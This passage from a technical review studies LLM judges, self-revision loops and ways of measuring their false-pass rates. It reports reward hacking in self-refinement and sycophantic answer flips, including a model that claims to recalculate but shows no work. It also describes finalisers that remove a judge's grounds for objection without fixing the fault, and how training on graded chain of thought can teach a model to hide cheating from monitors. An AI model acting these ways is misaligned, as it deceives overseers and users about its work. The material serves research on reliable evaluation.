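Zhang's results also show that the effect of revision depends heavily on how many first answers were right. When Llama-3.1-70B answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right ones to wrong, a ratio of 6.4. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it needed a ratio above 8.4 to improve accuracy, which instead fell by a point. On grade-school maths, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19% of its right answers to wrong but still gained 25.5 points, because so few of its first answers were right. Revising every answer lowered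 accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 settings.

A gate can avoid some of that loss. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer, using signals such as the model's confidence, whether to ask for a revision. With Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while gated revision raised it to 86.0%. But on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and gating eliminated the entire gain. Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the test data were independent of the choices made in training.

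Reasoning models have less to gain from a separate revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal improvements for them and suggests that they already correct themselves while drafting. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about verification. Even so, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models, chiefly Qwen3-32B, whose final answers changed from right to wrong under repeated pushback, although their written reasoning stayed correct. A judge that checked only the reasoning would pass such an answer.

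### Recalculating or giving way

Two models can change the same number of answers for very different reasons. Huang and Zhang (2026) separated these reasons in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* by replaying each conversation with and without the user's challenge. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The study's arithmetic task was to work out a counter's value after many rounds of a simple program and determine whether it passed a threshold.

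When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation. It wrote out calculations in 15% of replies without a challenge, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program, but after the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no work, and gave a new, wrong value.

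Most of the models in the study ran without extended reasoning, so Haiku might do better with it turned on. In a pipeline, it matters whether the finaliser redoes the disputed step or simply accepts the complaint, and a developer can partly tell which from the reply.

Giving a finaliser the draft's full working may also make it less likely to abandon the answer when a critic challenges it, whether the answer is right or wrong. When Sonnet's earlier answer included a full, correct derivation, a challenge made it abandon the answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than no challenge did, compared with 17 to 32 points when the answer gave just the value and the verdict. Under two of the challenges, a derivation with one corrupted step also made Sonnet less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer, although it still corrected the answer in 57% and 38% of replies. This evidence is tentative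 because the effect of correct derivations was unclear on new problems.

### Whether finalisers use valid criticism

A critique can be accurate and still have no effect on the final answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* by giving the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, for some tests, the full solution, so that its feedback would be as good as possible. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, had up to ten attempts to use it. The loop revised only wrong answers, so no model could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

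Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. The researchers estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it made full use of all sound feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that level on the AIME mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Another model, o4-mini, read the full record of each problem that the two Claude models had not solved after ten attempts. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback. Human labels on a sample agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. The 63% to 100% range excludes the problems that the models did solve, so it doesn't mean that models ignore most valid criticism.

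Detailed criticism helped a good deal. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the critic's explanations, compared with about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options the critic had already rejected. Jiang and colleagues partly fixed this by generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that the model had already tried. This works when the verdicts come from an answer key, but if an ordinary judge failed a right answer even once, that answer would be permanently excluded.

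*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more favourable results, using comments from real conversations. A larger model resolved 89% of the issues when it saw the user's comment and 70% when it had to improve the answer without it. A smaller model resolved 53% and 26% respectively. The comments gave the models information they lacked, but even with them the smaller model left nearly half of the issues unresolved.

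A model's criticism of its own answer can be worse than none. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. When the researchers also gave it its own guess about where the error was, it corrected 15.5%. Tyen and colleagues had found that knowing the true location of a mistake helps a model fix it, so a wrong guess probably directs the model to a correct step.

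The choice of finaliser may matter more than the choice of critic. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models with arguments against their correct answers. Which model received the argument affected the outcome more than which model wrote it. Models also dropped correct answers more often when the prompt presented the argument as their own. A finaliser that receives the critique as its own earlier message may therefore be more likely to drop a correct answer after a false critique, although the study did not test such a pipeline.

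### Merging several drafts

A finaliser that merges drafts can combine the correct parts of each, which a vote can't do. But it can also turn two sound drafts into a wrong answer. If one draft gives a company's sales in dollars and another gives its costs in euros, the merged answer might subtract the costs from the sales without converting the currency. A judge could have been right to pass both drafts, so the merged answer has to be judged separately.

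Much of the evidence on merging comes from questions with a single short answer. In EdgeJury, the reviews that reach the "chairman" call contain rankings, specific complaints and passages worth keeping. Kumar found that removing the reviews lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.6 points, so the chairman made some use of the criticism. The full system also beat majority voting. But the scored output on that test was a single letter, so the chairman was choosing an answer rather than combining text. The result is therefore limited evidence of whether a merged research brief would be accurate, and it comes from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

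In a debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues compared debate with majority voting, using GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths. Two rounds of debate, using nine responses in total, scored 83.0%. A vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%, and a vote over three scored 82.5%. When answers are short enough that matching ones can be counted, voting is worth trying before adding a call to merge them.

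### Revising until the judge passes

Many pipelines, including Huang and Yang's for Olympiad proofs, send the revised draft back to the judge and repeat until the draft passes. This loop can correct many errors, but because it stops only when the judge passes the draft, the errors that survive are mostly ones the judge can't detect.

A hypothetical loop starts with 100 drafts. The judge passes every correct draft, 10% of drafts with a visible fault and 90% of drafts with a hidden one. Each revision produces a correct draft 50% of the time, a draft with a visible fault 30% of the time and a draft with a hidden fault 20% of the time. The loop continues until every draft has passed.

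| | First drafts | Passed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 80 |
| With a fault the judge usually catches | 30 | 4 |
| With a fault the judge usually misses | 10 | 16 |

The loop is worth running because it raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. However, the pass rate rises from 72% to 100%, and hidden faults grow from a quarter of the errors to about four-fifths. Drafts that pass at the first attempt are right 83% of the time, compared with 70% for those that pass after revision. Running the same judge over the final answers would reveal very few faults.

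All of this can happen without the finaliser trying to win the judge's approval. The finaliser sees the judge's objections in the critique, and the easiest change may remove the grounds for an objection without fixing the fault. If the judge flags a claim's citation as weak, the finaliser can find a better source, but it can also delete the citation and state the claim more confidently. In the medical-image loop described earlier, the feedback mostly left wrong answers in place with the judge's approval.

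*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with human ratings over five rounds of revision. The same model acted as both author and judge, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Three people with a humanities background rated each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

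With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the human raters did, and its scores stayed high in the last round while the human ratings fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one revision or declined in the later rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was smaller with GPT-4, and the human ratings of its later versions were rising.

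The same GPT-3.5 model, given each essay without the revision history, produced scores close to the human ones. So the inflated scores came from taking part in the loop, not from a general weakness in judging essays. The inflation was clear when the author and the judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. This was a small experiment with old models, and essay quality is partly a matter of taste. Developers can still take the simple precaution of having a judge that took no part in the loop score the final version in a fresh context, although that judge may miss the same problems as the first.

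More recent work finds the same problem in other tasks. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for patent drafts levelled off under general revision but kept rising when the judge's own feedback guided the changes. The judge's agreement with a professional patent attorney varied widely between aspects of quality, so the higher scores don't establish that the drafts improved.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compares each output with a known correct table, so its measure of quality doesn't depend on taste. Models converted images of 748 tables into web code and regenerated it eight times using a judge's feedback. When one of two versions was clearly closer to the correct table, the judge still gave both the same score in 24% to 42% of cases. In those cases, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version has to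 pick at random and may replace a better table with a worse one.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that improved its outputs against a judge and learned to exploit phrasing that the judge favoured. The developers spent six rounds calibrating another judge, which rated code quality, against expert labels on 54 software projects. Four rounds of refining the scoring criteria did not help, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output.

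## Giving the judge tests, tools and training

If faults survive a revision loop, having the same judge review the same text again is unlikely to expose them. A developer can instead give the judge evidence it didn't produce, such as test results or a source document, or train it to find the faults it misses. How much the judge needs outside evidence depends on whether an answer is easier to check than to find.

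### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose a draft gives x = 3 as a root of x³ − 4x² + x + 6 = 0. Finding a root takes some algebra or guesswork, but checking this one takes a line of arithmetic: 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve cubic equations or to read the drafter's reasoning.

If the draft also claims that 3 is the only root, substituting 3 doesn't test that claim. The judge has to solve the equation to find any other roots (here, 2 and −1). A judge that passes the whole draft because substituting 3 gives zero has checked only that 3 is a root.

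General statements are easier to refute than to confirm. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge that tried only the first 40 values would find no error in the claim that the formula always gives a prime. Confirming a true claim of this kind takes a proof, and checking a proof written in prose means following every step and noticing anything missing. This is often easier than finding the proof, but much harder than substituting a number.

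Adamczewski and Bloom had to deal with this difference when they designed their test on open Erdős problems. Two earlier collections of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, used only questions whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems require a general proof, so they don't fit that format. The checking programs can also be unreliable. In July 2026 FrontierMath: Open Problems dropped two problems because their programs could not dependably recognise correct solutions.

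There may be no easy way to check a factual claim with no source, such as the date of a treaty, because the judge has to recall the same fact as the drafter. When Jin and colleagues re-asked 1,503 medical-image questions that models had answered wrongly, the models got only 125 right (8%). A judge that answers the question again would rarely have the correct answer to compare with the draft.

When a judge has only its own reasoning, a pass on such a question is little more than a second opinion from a model that tends to repeat its mistakes. The same model can judge well when an answer is easy to check, as the results on logical conditions showed, but only if it does the check. The puzzle judges in the debate study could have tested the drafter's rule on the worked examples, but they usually didn't.

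### What each external check certifies

External evidence can let the judge check an answer instead of having to solve the question itself. What a pass means then depends on that evidence.

| Evidence | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | The program gave the expected outputs on the inputs tried | Other inputs; whether the tests match the request |
| Operating the application | The features tried worked on that occasion | Features and combinations that nobody tried |
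| Source document | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right; what the draft left out |
| Reference answer | The answer agrees with the reference | Errors in the reference; faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the question |

**Program tests.** If a wrong program fails on 5% of inputs, it has about a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests (0.95¹⁰) and about a 5% chance of passing 60. But extra tests help only if they include inputs that can trigger the fault. The HumanEval program that converted decimals to whole numbers would have passed any number of tests that used only whole numbers.

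A model that writes both a program and its tests may make the same mistake in both. If it reads "numbers up to 10" as excluding 10, for example, the wrong program can pass the wrong tests. In Shinn and colleagues' loop, which relied on model-written tests, false passes were rare on one set of problems and common on another. Model-written tests can also improve on existing ones. Elasky and colleagues scored programs with CodeContests+, a rebuilt collection of programming problems whose model-written tests accept more correct programs and fewer wrong ones than the original tests.

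Some faults are easiest to find by using the software. Anthropic's evaluator, for example, pressed a record button and found that the button recorded nothing. But the number of possible states soon exceeds what an evaluator can try. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, so an evaluator that tries 30 covers about 3%.

**Source documents.** If the prompt includes the treaty's text, the judge can read the date instead of recalling it. This works only if the pipeline finds the right passage. Failed searches may explain why looking up references led to more false alarms in the HALLMARK tests, since a real paper looks invented if the search doesn't return it.

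With a reference answer, a judge only has to compare two texts. In the medical-image study, a model scored answers by comparing each one with a reference answer, and an expert who couldn't see its verdicts agreed with 98 of 100. The study's judges, which worked from the image without a reference, were wrong 48.5% of the time. The two tasks are too different for this to be a controlled comparison, but GPT-4 also passed far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it had a reference solution.

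Reference answers rarely exist for the questions users ask, so they are mainly useful for testing and training judges. Matching a reference answer also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on final answers often claimed that invalid proofs were correct, even when the flaws were obvious.

**A formal proof** gives the strongest pass of the five. Comparator, the checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used, starts from a trusted copy of the conjecture in Lean's language. It accepts a submission only if it proves that exact statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and passes a fresh run through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. These rules stop a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or leaving a placeholder where the hard step should be. The user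 still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox (the sealed environment) in which Comparator runs.

An automated system had translated 18 conjectures from the test into Lean, and Bloom read every translation to confirm that the formal statement matched the question. This check matters because a question can have more than one formal version. Problem 741, from an earlier search, concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third. Both proofs were valid, but a reader told only that the system had "solved problem 741" would not know which version it had answered.

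A formal checker can also reject correct mathematics. A model's correct argument may depend on standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's library, and proving those results in Lean can take more work than the argument itself. The false-pass rate is close to zero, but the true-pass rate may be low if the model can't fully translate its correct drafts into Lean.

### Whether the judge uses the evidence

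Jin and colleagues tested how much a judge gains from a single relevant fact. They took 40 medical images, each with a box marking one region, and asked five models to judge claims about whether the box's centre was left of, right of, above or below the image's midpoint. The prompt contained either no extra fact, a true coordinate on the wrong axis, or the coordinate that settled the question.

| Fact in the prompt | Correct verdicts, all attempts | Correct verdicts, usable replies only |
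|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 55% |
| Coordinate on the wrong axis | 44% | 53% |
| Coordinate that settles the question | 57% | 60% |

Only the relevant coordinate helped. Even with it, the judges failed to give a correct verdict in 43% of attempts, although they only had to compare one number with the midpoint. Larger models should do better at this, but the result shows that a pipeline can give a judge decisive evidence and still get a wrong verdict. Using an ordinary program is safer where it can make the comparison.

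In another test, the researchers marked the relevant part of the image without supplying a fact. The judges became stricter, but by nearly the same amount for wrong answers (8 points) as for right ones (6 points), so they didn't clearly get better at telling them apart. Marking the relevant area may not help a judge that lacks the information needed to assess it.

### MirageCheck: one observation instead of an opinion

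A general question such as "Is this answer correct?" makes it easy for a judge to agree. Jin and colleagues gave one small model, Phi-4-Multimodal, 68 pairs of opposite yes-or-no answers, one answer at a time, and it passed both answers in 63 of the pairs. Their method, MirageCheck, replaces the general question with one about a visible detail that would differ if the answer were wrong.

MirageCheck rechecks only answers that the judge has already passed. Suppose the draft says a chest X-ray shows air around a lung. The model first answers the question again without seeing the draft, and this time says the X-ray shows fluid. The method then has three steps, each in a fresh context:

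1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that separates them, such as "Is the area beside the lung dark or white?"
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes, for example that the area is white, and nothing later can change that record.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the draft's. Air looks dark on an X-ray and fluid looks white, so it chooses fluid, and the draft loses its pass.

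The second answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote, which matters because it is often wrong too. Hiding the answers during the Measure step also helps, since revealing them raised the false-pass rate by 3 points.

Across the five question sets, the average false-pass rate was 73% with ordinary self-verification and 40% with MirageCheck. The abstract reports an average reduction of 14.6 points relative to the strongest competing method. The results by model match that figure, but the results by question set imply a reduction of 19.4 points.

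The method also rejects more right answers. On one set, PMC-VQA, the false-pass rate fell from 72% to 40%, but the share of right answers rejected rose from 15% to 31%. With 1,000 answers, of which 41% are right (the study's average), this change would remove about 190 wrong answers and 68 right ones from the passes. The precision of a pass would rise from 45% to 54%, so nearly half of the passed answers would still be wrong.

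Part of the reduction could have come from rejecting more answers of every kind. To test this, the researchers revoked the same number of passes at random, which made the judge worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. MirageCheck made the judge better at this on four of the five sets. On the fifth, MedXpert-QA, the judge stayed close to chance, so there the method mostly made it stricter.

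MirageCheck needs about nine calls per answer, but the extra calls alone don't explain the gain. On two sets of questions, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts passed 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck passed 56%. This comparison covers fewer than half of the sampled answers, because the rest lacked a usable verdict from at least one method.

Over five rounds of revision, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary feedback but ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck therefore prevented the decline without meaningfully improving accuracy. It revoked many false passes, but the model still had to find the right answer itself.

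In the debate study, a specific critique gave judges of code a similar check. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit of a longer debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Training a critic to report real faults

A developer can also train the critic. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to review model-written code. Elasky and colleagues cite it among the evidence that model critiques help people find flaws, though critics can also invent problems.

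Training that rewards only the verdict can encourage a critic to invent faults. Suppose a proof is wrong because it divides by zero in step six. A critic that fails it for an imaginary error in step two still gives the right verdict and receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek designed DeepSeekMath-V2 to avoid this.

They started with 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to describe each proof's faults and predict its score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward for the score is

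$$R_{score} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

To penalise invented faults, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's report. It asks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts had graded a set of reports for it to learn from. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{format} \times R_{score} \times R_{meta}$$

where $R_{format}$ is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't, and $R_{meta}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported by an imaginary fault can now earn nothing.

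The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second check is therefore more useful for revising work than for deciding whether it passes. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality grades and the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect reports that fit the meta-verifier's grading rather than reports an expert would prefer.

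The verifier's instructions also forbid a proof from relying on a published result unless it proves that result too. The judge may not be able to recall whether a cited theorem exists and says what the proof claims, but it can read the proof to check whether the result is proved there. This rule would have flagged the solution to Erdős problem 652, which cited a 1992 theorem that nobody could find, but it would also fail much ordinary research, which constantly cites earlier theorems.

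As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof received a score of 1 only if no run produced a confirmed fault. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. This process replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The risk is that the verifier misses a fault in every run, so the process labels the proof perfect and the next verifier learns to pass it.

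For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the top proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
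| Putnam 2024 (university students) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is among the best evidence that a judge working only from prose can give a reliable pass. By contrast, the Olympiad pipeline's passes on advanced problems had low precision. But the DeepSeek result covers only 24 problems from public contests, and its initial drafts were probably much better than the Olympiad pipeline's.

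Xu and colleagues achieved a smaller gain with their small mathematics model. They first trained it to imitate 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5. It then accepted 98.8% of its right answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Next, they rewarded it whenever its verdict on its final answer matched the answer key. Rejection of wrong answers rose to 42.6%, and acceptance of right ones fell to 89.8%. If half of its answers were right, the precision of a pass would rise from 53% to 61%. The trained model can judge answers to new questions without an answer key.

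### When passes become a training reward

DeepSeek also used its verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds that earn a high reward. This is riskier than filtering a fixed set of drafts, where a false pass adds a wrong item to the data. In reinforcement learning, a false pass also makes the model more likely to produce similar drafts, which the judge will pass again. As Elasky and colleagues put it, false passes teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false fails only withhold a reward from good answers.

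An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. On hard problems, 99% of a model's drafts are honest attempts, and a tenth of these are right. The other 1% use a phrase that hides a missing step. The judge passes every honest draft that is right, fails every honest draft that is wrong, and passes 90% of the drafts with the phrase. In each new round, honest drafts and drafts with the phrase make up the same shares of the model's output as they did of the previous round's passes.

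| | Drafts with the phrase | *F* | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After one round | 8% | 8% | 55% |
| After two rounds | 45% | 43% | 12% |
| After three rounds | 88% | 80% | 1.5% |

The judge's false-pass rate rises from 1% to 80% because the drafts change, even though it responds to each kind of draft the same way throughout. This example leaves out that real training also improves honest attempts, but it shows why a developer can't measure *F* once before training and assume it will stay the same.

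Shao and colleagues noticed a related problem with self-assessment. When their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof's score and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. If the self-assessment is otherwise well argued, the formula gives these rewards:

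| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model now scores higher for admitting a failure than for hiding one that the verifier can detect. But a wrong proof that fools both the verifier and the meta-verifier still scores 1.00. The researchers' main protection against this was to keep retraining the verifier on the model's newest proofs so that it could learn to find their faults.

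Letting the judge read the model's private working creates a different problem, because training on the judge's verdicts may teach the model to hide cheating. Suppose a coding model writes in its chain of thought that it will copy the expected test outputs into the program instead of solving the task, and then does so. If the judge reads this and gives a low reward, the model can improve its reward by solving the task properly or by copying the outputs without mentioning it. The second change would leave the cheating in place and remove the clearest evidence of it.

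The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, the graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and a separate live monitoring system should be able to alert a person and pause a training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitors can detect cheating more reliably when a model states its intention in its chain of thought.

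Hiding the reasoning from graders can make their pass verdicts less reliable, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on factual questions showed. The DeepSeek verifier avoids much of this conflict because it grades written proofs, where the argument is itself the product. Developers also have less reason to hide the reasoning when a pipeline only decides which answers to release, since its verdicts don't change the model. That changes if they later train a model on the drafts that passed.

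## Measuring a gate before relying on it

Published values of *T* and *F* vary too much for developers to infer from them how reliable a pass from their own pipeline is. GPT-4o's false-pass rate alone ranged from zero on short programs to at least 46% on feedback for students. To measure their own values, developers need drafts that people have labelled right or wrong, and few researchers collect these. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of those using a model judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

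### Collecting and labelling drafts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the real pipeline on real questions and save a random sample of drafts before the gate acts on them.
2. Have an expert label each draft right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Split the labelled drafts into two sets. Use one to improve the judge's prompt and keep the other aside.
4. Once the prompt is final, run the judge on the second set, with the same conversation format and settings as in the pipeline.
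5. Calculate *T* and *F* separately for each type of task, and *F* for each type of error.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide based on work with more than 30 companies, suggests finding the one person whose judgement defines success, such as a lawyer for a legal product. The expert gives each output a pass or a fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. The best critiques then go into the judge model's prompt as examples.

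The critiques show which flaws the expert considers serious enough to fail a reply. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a flight as requested but doesn't ask the customer to confirm first. The expert calls this a critical oversight but still passes the reply, because it did what the customer wanted. A judge without that example could notice the same oversight and fail the reply.

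The guide's rule of thumb is to start with about 30 examples and continue until no new kinds of failure appear. That is enough to learn what goes wrong, but not to measure *F*. If 90% of drafts are right, 30 drafts contain only about three wrong ones.

Drafts from elsewhere are a poor substitute for the pipeline's own when testing a judge. If the judge will grade its own model's work, testing it on other drafts tends to overstate its accuracy, because it didn't write them and is less likely to share the false beliefs behind their mistakes. Even a judge unrelated to the drafter can do much better on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows *T* − *F*, which is 100 points for a perfect judge and zero for one whose verdicts carry no information.

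| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 40 points | 52 points |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 64 points | 67 points |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 9 points | 38 points |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 18 points | 53 points |

The differences in maths could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large. A developer who tested Gemma 4 on Qwen's biology answers would think it a fair judge, then find it nearly useless on Gemma 3's. Mistral Large also judged Gemma 3's answers poorly, so the fact that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 are from the same family can't be the whole explanation.

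An average over different types of error can also mislead. A judge that catches every formatting slip but misses half of the dangerous doses could have a low average *F*. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a design that pairs each faulty run of a medical agent with a correct version of the same run. The design counts misses by type of fault and by potential harm, and counts false alarms on the correct runs separately.

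Labelling mistakes distort the measured *F* most when nearly all drafts are right. Suppose 540 of 600 drafts are right, and the expert mislabels 2% of those as wrong. About 11 right drafts are then counted with the 60 wrong ones, and the judge correctly passes most of the 11. With *T* at 96%, *F* would appear to be about 15% even if the judge had caught every wrong draft. A second expert should therefore recheck the apparent false passes. They should also recheck a sample of the cases where judge and expert agreed, because both may have made the same mistake, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

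### How many wrong drafts it takes

A judge that passes none of the wrong drafts in a test may still have an *F* above zero. If its true rate is *F*, the chance of a clean result on *n* wrong drafts is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest *F* that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$F_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim that *F* is under 5%, a developer needs to test about 60 wrong drafts and find no false passes. If 90% of drafts are right, finding 60 wrong ones means labelling about 600 drafts, and if 99% are right, about 6,000. Each false pass in the test raises the number of wrong drafts needed.

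| False passes in the test | Wrong drafts needed to show *F* is under 5% | Drafts to label if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 590 |
| 1 | 93 | 930 |
| 2 | 124 | 1,240 |
| 3 | 153 | 1,530 |

A separate claim about each type of error needs this many wrong drafts of each type.

With its strictest prompt, GPT-4o passed none of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs, so by this rule its *F* on such programs is probably below 1.8%. DeepSeek's contest results included only four top-ranked proofs that were less than fully correct. Even if its verifier had rejected all four, its *F* could plausibly be as high as 53%.

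*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, gives a good example of this validation. A model judge decided whether each agent had held back. After several changes to the rubric, three people labelled 200 responses, and the judge disagreed with their majority on only four. In all four, it wrongly reported that the agent had held back. It missed none of the roughly 64 cases where the agent really had, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still have been almost 5%. In a second round, three annotators from outside the team labelled 80 responses to new tasks, and the judge made one error of each kind.

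A developer who only needs to know how reliable current passes are can label a random sample of passed drafts. If none of 300 is wrong, probably fewer than 1% of current passes are wrong. This measures precision directly, without estimates of *T* or *F*. But it doesn't show whether errors are rare because the judge catches bad drafts or because the drafting model seldom writes them, so the figure may not hold if the questions get harder.

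### From the pass rate to the true accuracy

A developer who has measured *T* and *F* can also estimate *a*, the share of drafts that are right in an unlabelled batch, from the batch's observed pass rate *p*. The correction described with the Singapore study gives *a* = (*p* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is needed because a lenient judge's pass rate changes little with the quality of the drafts. If the judge passes 96% of correct drafts (*T* = 0.96) and 75% of incorrect ones (*F* = 0.75), the pass rate is 94% when 90% of drafts are correct and still 86% when only half are.

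The same weakness makes the correction unstable. At an observed pass rate of 94%, the estimate of about 90% rises to 92% if *F* is really 0.70 and falls to 88% if it is 0.80. Errors in *T* matter even more. Lowering *T* by one point raises the estimate to 95%, and raising it by one point lowers the estimate to 86%. The formula divides by *T* − *F*, so it magnifies errors when the two rates are close. An error in this judge's observed pass rate grows almost fivefold, but for a judge with *T* at 0.9 and *F* at 0.1 it would grow by only a quarter.

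Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to put a margin of error on the result. For *n* unlabelled drafts, and a labelled set with *m*₀ wrong drafts and *m*₁ right ones, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\dfrac{F(1-F)}{m_0} + a^2\dfrac{T(1-T)}{m_1}}{(T-F)^2}$$

Suppose the lenient judge reads 10,000 new drafts, and the developer has labelled 600 other drafts and found 60 wrong. An estimate from the judge's verdicts that 90% of the new drafts are right then has a margin of about 9 points either way. If the developer had instead labelled 600 of the new drafts and counted the right ones, the margin would be only 2.4 points, and the judge's verdicts would have added nothing useful.

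Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be to beat counting by hand with the same number of labels. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong drafts must be correct on at least 85% of each when half the drafts are right, and on about 93% when nine-tenths are. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot replies, and none qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini qualified on an easier set of comparisons.

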